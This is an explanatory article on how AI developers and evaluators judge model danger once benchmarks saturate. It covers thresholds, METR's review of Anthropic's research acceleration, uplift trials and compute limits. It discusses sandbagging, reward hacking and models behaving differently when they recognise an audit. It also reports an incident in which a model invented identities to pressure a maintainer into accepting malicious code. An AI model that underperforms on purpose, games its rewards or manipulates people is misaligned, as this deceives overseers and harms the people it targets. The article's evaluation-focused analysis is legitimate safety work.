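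When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a plan. If the company judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when new evidence shows that the old threshold was too low. But if a developer moves the threshold every time a model reaches it, the threshold no longer works as a warning, so each move needs to be justified by something other than the saturated test.

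### Checking for hidden ability and broken tests

Evaluators also know roughly what score to expect on a saturated test. If a model's predecessors scored 93%, a score of 80% needs an explanation, which could be a fault in the testing software, a side effect of training or the model refusing to answer. With 37 challenges and 30 attempts at each, the standard error from random variation between attempts is less than one percentage point, so even a drop of three points would stand out.

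A failure could also be sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. On a test this easy, that possibility can make a failure evidence that the model is above the threshold. Suppose 10% of models are above the threshold and 30% of those fail the saturated test on purpose, while 10% of the models below it fail because they lack the ability. A failure then raises the chance that a model is above the threshold from 10% to 25%.

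Zvi argues that comparing related abilities is a better defence against sandbagging than the checks Anthropic ran. He says evaluators should ask why if a model improves at harmless biology but not at the dangerous kind. He was suspicious of Opus 4.6 for this reason. It did better than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on several biology tests, but on one of the two virology tests it scored 79%, compared with 84.5% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for Sonnet 4.5. These scores were the best of five attempts, so luck may explain some of the decline.

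Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that this method could easily miss a subtle form that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. Saturated tests can also miss sandbagging, because a model could perform normally on easy tests, where the expected scores are known, and hold back only on new, harder ones.

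### Screening weaker models

A test that the best models have saturated may still distinguish between weaker ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with preliminary tests that take few resources to run. Google DeepMind may run lighter versions of its tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that an updated model is still below a threshold.

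Screening with a saturated test works well when few models are likely to be dangerous. Suppose 1% of small models are above the threshold and 99% of those pass the test, but only 5% of the others do. About 94% of the small models fail and need no further testing, since only about one in 9,400 of them is above the threshold. The 6% that pass each have about a 17% chance of being above it, which is high enough to justify a full assessment.

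Models that anyone can download need a wider margin, because their developers can't take them back if someone later finds a better way to use them. As the code-speedup result showed, new tools alone can more than double a score. Screening also works only for a limited time, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so small models will eventually saturate the same tests.

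### Retiring the tests

Anthropic decided to drop its first set of AI research tests, and expected to drop most of the others, because they no longer helped rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Running them takes time when a release is close, and Anthropic was already relying on Opus 4.6 itself to fix faults in its testing software. A long table of results can also make a safety case look stronger than it is if most of the tests could no longer change the decision.

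A developer that drops a saturated test completely loses a check for sandbagging and a quick way to screen smaller models. It could keep a few saturated tests for those purposes without counting them as evidence that its strongest model is below a safety threshold.

The larger problem is that inability arguments stop working once models have the ability. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes a prediction by the researcher Buck Shlegeris that these arguments would fail within a year, and that developers would then have to show that their safeguards could contain a capable model. According to Webull, saturation had by August 2026 made Anthropic less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

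## What developers use once the tests are saturated

A developer whose strongest model passes every automated test still has to decide which safeguards the model needs. The method that takes the least work is to compare it with an earlier model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among large AI companies, a developer can treat a model as safe if it performs consistently worse than one already judged safe. It can also release a model with the same safeguards as an earlier one of similar ability. The Forum recommends using unsaturated benchmarks for these comparisons. But a new flagship model is usually more capable than all earlier ones, so the developer can't rely on their safety assessments and needs other evidence.

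### Checking a new model against the trend

One option is to check whether a model is further ahead than past progress would predict. Anthropic fits a straight line to earlier models' AECI scores by date, then compares the new model's score with the score the line predicts for its date. A score well above the line could mean that AI has begun to speed up the company's own research, which is one of the dangers its safety policy covers.

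The line rose by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 points above the line, was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, which put it less than a month ahead.

Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so outsiders can't easily check the result against their own.

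A single model above the trend line could reflect a one-off jump or faster progress. If progress had doubled in speed, a model would be 5.8 points above the old line after about five months, but a larger model could be that far above it as soon as it was finished, with no change in pace. Only later models can distinguish the two explanations, because the gap stays at 5.8 points after a one-off jump but reaches 13.6 points after a year at double speed.

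The analyst also has to keep the original trend line fixed. If Anthropic refitted it to the latest models, the line would steepen along with progress, and every new model would look normal. Even with a fixed line, the check only shows whether a model departs from the trend. Models that follow the trend still become more capable, and eventually one of them will be dangerous.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

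In November 2026 METR published a much more detailed study of the same question. From August to October, its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

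Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, so the scores that matter most for the estimate are among the least precise.

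A jump could explain part of the change. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits quite well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could support a case for a jump with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

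Figures that Anthropic published a month later support this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. That is a rise of 10.5 points in about three months, compared with the three to four points expected from the old trend. Three models are too few to estimate a slope reliably, and they may differ in size.

METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this judgment very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

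The LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI the same benefit a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's later speed-up was about as large. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

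This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the duration of Anthropic's is no evidence that AI is responsible. However, reinforcement learning can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, since pretraining comes first. Larger models or better data might explain that without any help from AI. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much each stage of training had improved and why.

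METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

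*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Most of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the doubling extends to messier work.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for reaching it in the version of the policy that took effect in July. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's automation of the research, rather than more compute or other resources, is plausibly the cause.

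Anthropic had just stated in the filing for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had probably already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

The evidence supports her reading without settling it. The estimate of 1.9 is just under two, and its interval extends well to either side. The second condition is also open to interpretation. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That falls short if the threshold requires AI to do all of the doubling, but Anthropic roughly met it if AI only has to be the main cause.

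In August, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

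A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A threshold on the pace of progress can't saturate as a benchmark does, but rough measurements can likewise leave it unclear whether models have crossed it.

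### What staff think of their own speed

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra offers a rough calculation that reconciles this figure with a doubling of overall progress.

Cotra treats ability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of the same compute. If the logarithm of compute grows by c a year and the logarithm of the multipliers by m, the logarithm of ability grows by c + m. To double that rate while compute grows as before, the multipliers have to grow by 2m + c, or 2 + c/m times their old rate. This factor is 3 if compute and methods contributed equally before the speed-up, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about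 the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the speed of discovery depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experimental compute, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without more compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's current figure is about 10.

The match with 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the inputs are guesses and a different balance between labour and compute would change the result greatly. Staff estimates are unreliable too. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Tools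 have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't show that people have got better at judging their own speed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises how Anthropic reported an earlier survey. Redwood Research wants to know exactly what the company asked and how long people spent on their answers. It would also like senior staff such as Kaplan to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity, even if they can't publish all their reasons. If Anthropic thinks the survey means little, Redwood Research suggests leaving it out of future system cards.

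### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Because surveys, trends and expert opinion don't give a simple pass or fail, Anthropic changed its rules in February 2026, adopting version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to decide on safeguards. This version relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on regular Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its case for how dangerous its models are overall, given their abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

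The case for the change follows from Claude Opus 4.6, when tests could neither show that the model had crossed a threshold nor rule it out. A report on overall risk can combine weak pieces of evidence and account for safeguards that make a capable model acceptable. Anthropic also argued that stopping while less careful competitors continued might not make the world safer.

Critics complained that the new version weakened the company's commitments. In earlier versions, the company tied specific protections to specific thresholds and promised to hold back if the protections weren't ready. An outsider could in principle catch the company breaking such a promise, but it's much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to weigh the risks carefully, especially when it decides how much evidence to publish.

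METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate. When it reviewed the August report, it saw a private version and much other internal data. It accepted the main conclusion but disputed Anthropic's description of its own position relative to the threshold. Outside reviewers can therefore find real faults in the arguments in these reports, but only if they see considerably more than the public does.

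The policy still has thresholds, such as the one for doubled progress. That threshold depends on the company's progress over many months, so no single test of a new model can determine whether it has been met.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers' frameworks follow the same general plan but differ somewhat in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some list the safeguards a model needs once it has a dangerous ability, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

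The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI first runs automated tests that can flag when a model may have reached one of these levels. It can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as trials with people or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and places the alert thresholds described earlier below them.

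Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define a danger level for AI research partly by the pace of progress, but their standards differ. One of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical level was a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework referred to a substantial acceleration over historical rates but gave no number. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic's threshold would be met, OpenAI's criterion would not, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was substantial.

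OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both acted cautiously when their tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of capability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for weapons-related knowledge.

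A developer that assumes a model has a dangerous ability no longer has to prove that the model lacks it, but still needs a test for the next level of that ability. Once OpenAI treats every new model as High, for example, it needs a test for Critical.

### Trials with people

Trials with people measure how much a model helps someone, which is closer to the actual danger than a benchmark score is. The Forum distinguishes two designs. A bottleneck assessment tests one step that experts think stops most attackers, such as practical laboratory skill. If the model can't help novices past that step, the developer can argue that the rest of the attack would fail too. A threat simulation covers a large part of the attack and compares people who have the model with people who don't.

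The bottleneck design is cheaper but relies on the experts having picked the right step. If attackers could avoid laboratory work by ordering a service, a model's weakness in the laboratory would offer little protection. A threat simulation doesn't rely on that assumption, but it takes longer and requires many more participants than most companies recruit.

Suppose 10% of novices with only the internet finish a project, compared with 20% of those who also have the model. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a true doubling of the success rate could easily look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 200 people in each group.

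Trials have ceilings as well. Companies often report results as a ratio, the score with AI divided by the score without it. If the group without AI scores 40%, the ratio can't exceed 2.5 even if everyone with AI scores 100%, so a danger threshold of 3 could never be reached on that task. The ratio can also fall while models improve if the comparison group gets better at finding help, and it's increasingly difficult to give that group internet access without also giving it some access to AI.

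Trials can also be too slow to keep up with new releases. Anthropic's chart lists Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August. If a trial starting at Fable 5's release took three months to recruit for, run and grade, it would have produced results only after Fable 5.1 was out.

Expert red-teaming is faster. Specialists can follow up a half-useful answer or notice that a plan would fail for a reason no answer key mentions. If they get the model to do something dangerous, that is direct evidence that it can, but a failure may mean that they had too little time or did not know the best way to use the model. Their judgment also becomes less useful when the model knows more than they do, because they may not recognise a good idea that is new to them.

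### Harder cybersecurity tests

Models have outgrown public tests most clearly in hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Armadin co-founder David Slater considered those tests "useless". Many consisted of scripted puzzles or old software bugs, which models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could handle easily.

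Once tests are saturated, developers use longer, more realistic ones, such as AISI's 20-hour exercise The Last Ones, described earlier. In the United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the strongest models. Secret tests are less likely to leak into training data and can include methods too dangerous to publish. But outside researchers can't audit them for faulty tasks, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed how many faulty tasks a developer's own checks can miss.

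More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. Bot Mutiny links to a report that Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. According to an OpenAI report that dprkay links to, OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached on 19 July 2026 during tests on the ExploitGym benchmark.

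Such incidents reveal abilities that a scripted puzzle could not, and they have no maximum score. But they make poor measurements because they happen under unplanned conditions and are hard to repeat with the next model. Evaluators who respond by isolating the model more strictly make the test safer but less like a real attack.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Most of these methods assess a model after it exists. Pachocki's proposal, in which companies pause at agreed limits until they can monitor and understand their models better, would apply earlier. According to 机器之心, he would base the limits partly on pretraining loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. His other reasons are that it may indicate abilities no test has yet revealed and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage he considers potentially risky.

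Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

His second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. A combined ability score is harder to manipulate. To lower it, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch the misreporting.

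The third objection concerns what companies would do instead. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by the wrong means. He supports this with misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together, where lower is better:

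| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, but Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't show what would happen if a company used more of it on a small model.

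Lower loss also carries a risk, because models can then do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well. On balance, he thinks restricting only pretraining would be riskier.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this list of objections suggests. In Kaplan's summary, Pachocki's common limits would use "loss and other measurements", while most of the objections apply only to a rule based on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add evidence about ability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people remain involved.

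Neither proposal fully explains how to combine several measures. If a company must stop when any one measure crosses its limit, it can't avoid stopping by manipulating a single number, but false alarms become more common. If it must stop only when every measure crosses its limit, one distorted or saturated measure is enough to let it continue. Companies would also have to agree on one ability index, since Anthropic's and Epoch AI's give different scores to the strongest models.

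Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, to check the results. These evaluators could test the strongest models before release, when the models may already be speeding up research. Kaplan also supports waiting some days between finishing a new model and using it to develop the next one, to allow time for these tests.

### Compute thresholds in law

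Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler measure, training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. Unlike a benchmark score, training compute has no ceiling and doesn't depend on an answer key. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so regulators can identify the models that need scrutiny without waiting for test results.

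Compute has become a poor guide to ability. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less, and that these included some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there notes that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

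Many strong Claude models would therefore fall below the American threshold. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many would also fall below the European one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which would cover more models, but only for a short time. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

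Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even with no limit on its pace. backslashN worries about the consequences for international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large computing centres. If a dangerous model needs less compute than such a centre provides, someone could train it at a site that isn't monitored.

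Compute may still be a useful measure across a whole company. Kaplan describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run. A rule based on total research compute would cover work that a limit on single runs would not, though regulators would need to see how a company divides its compute.

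Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The third has so far been difficult for outsiders to verify. METR's assessment was originally meant to cover how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.
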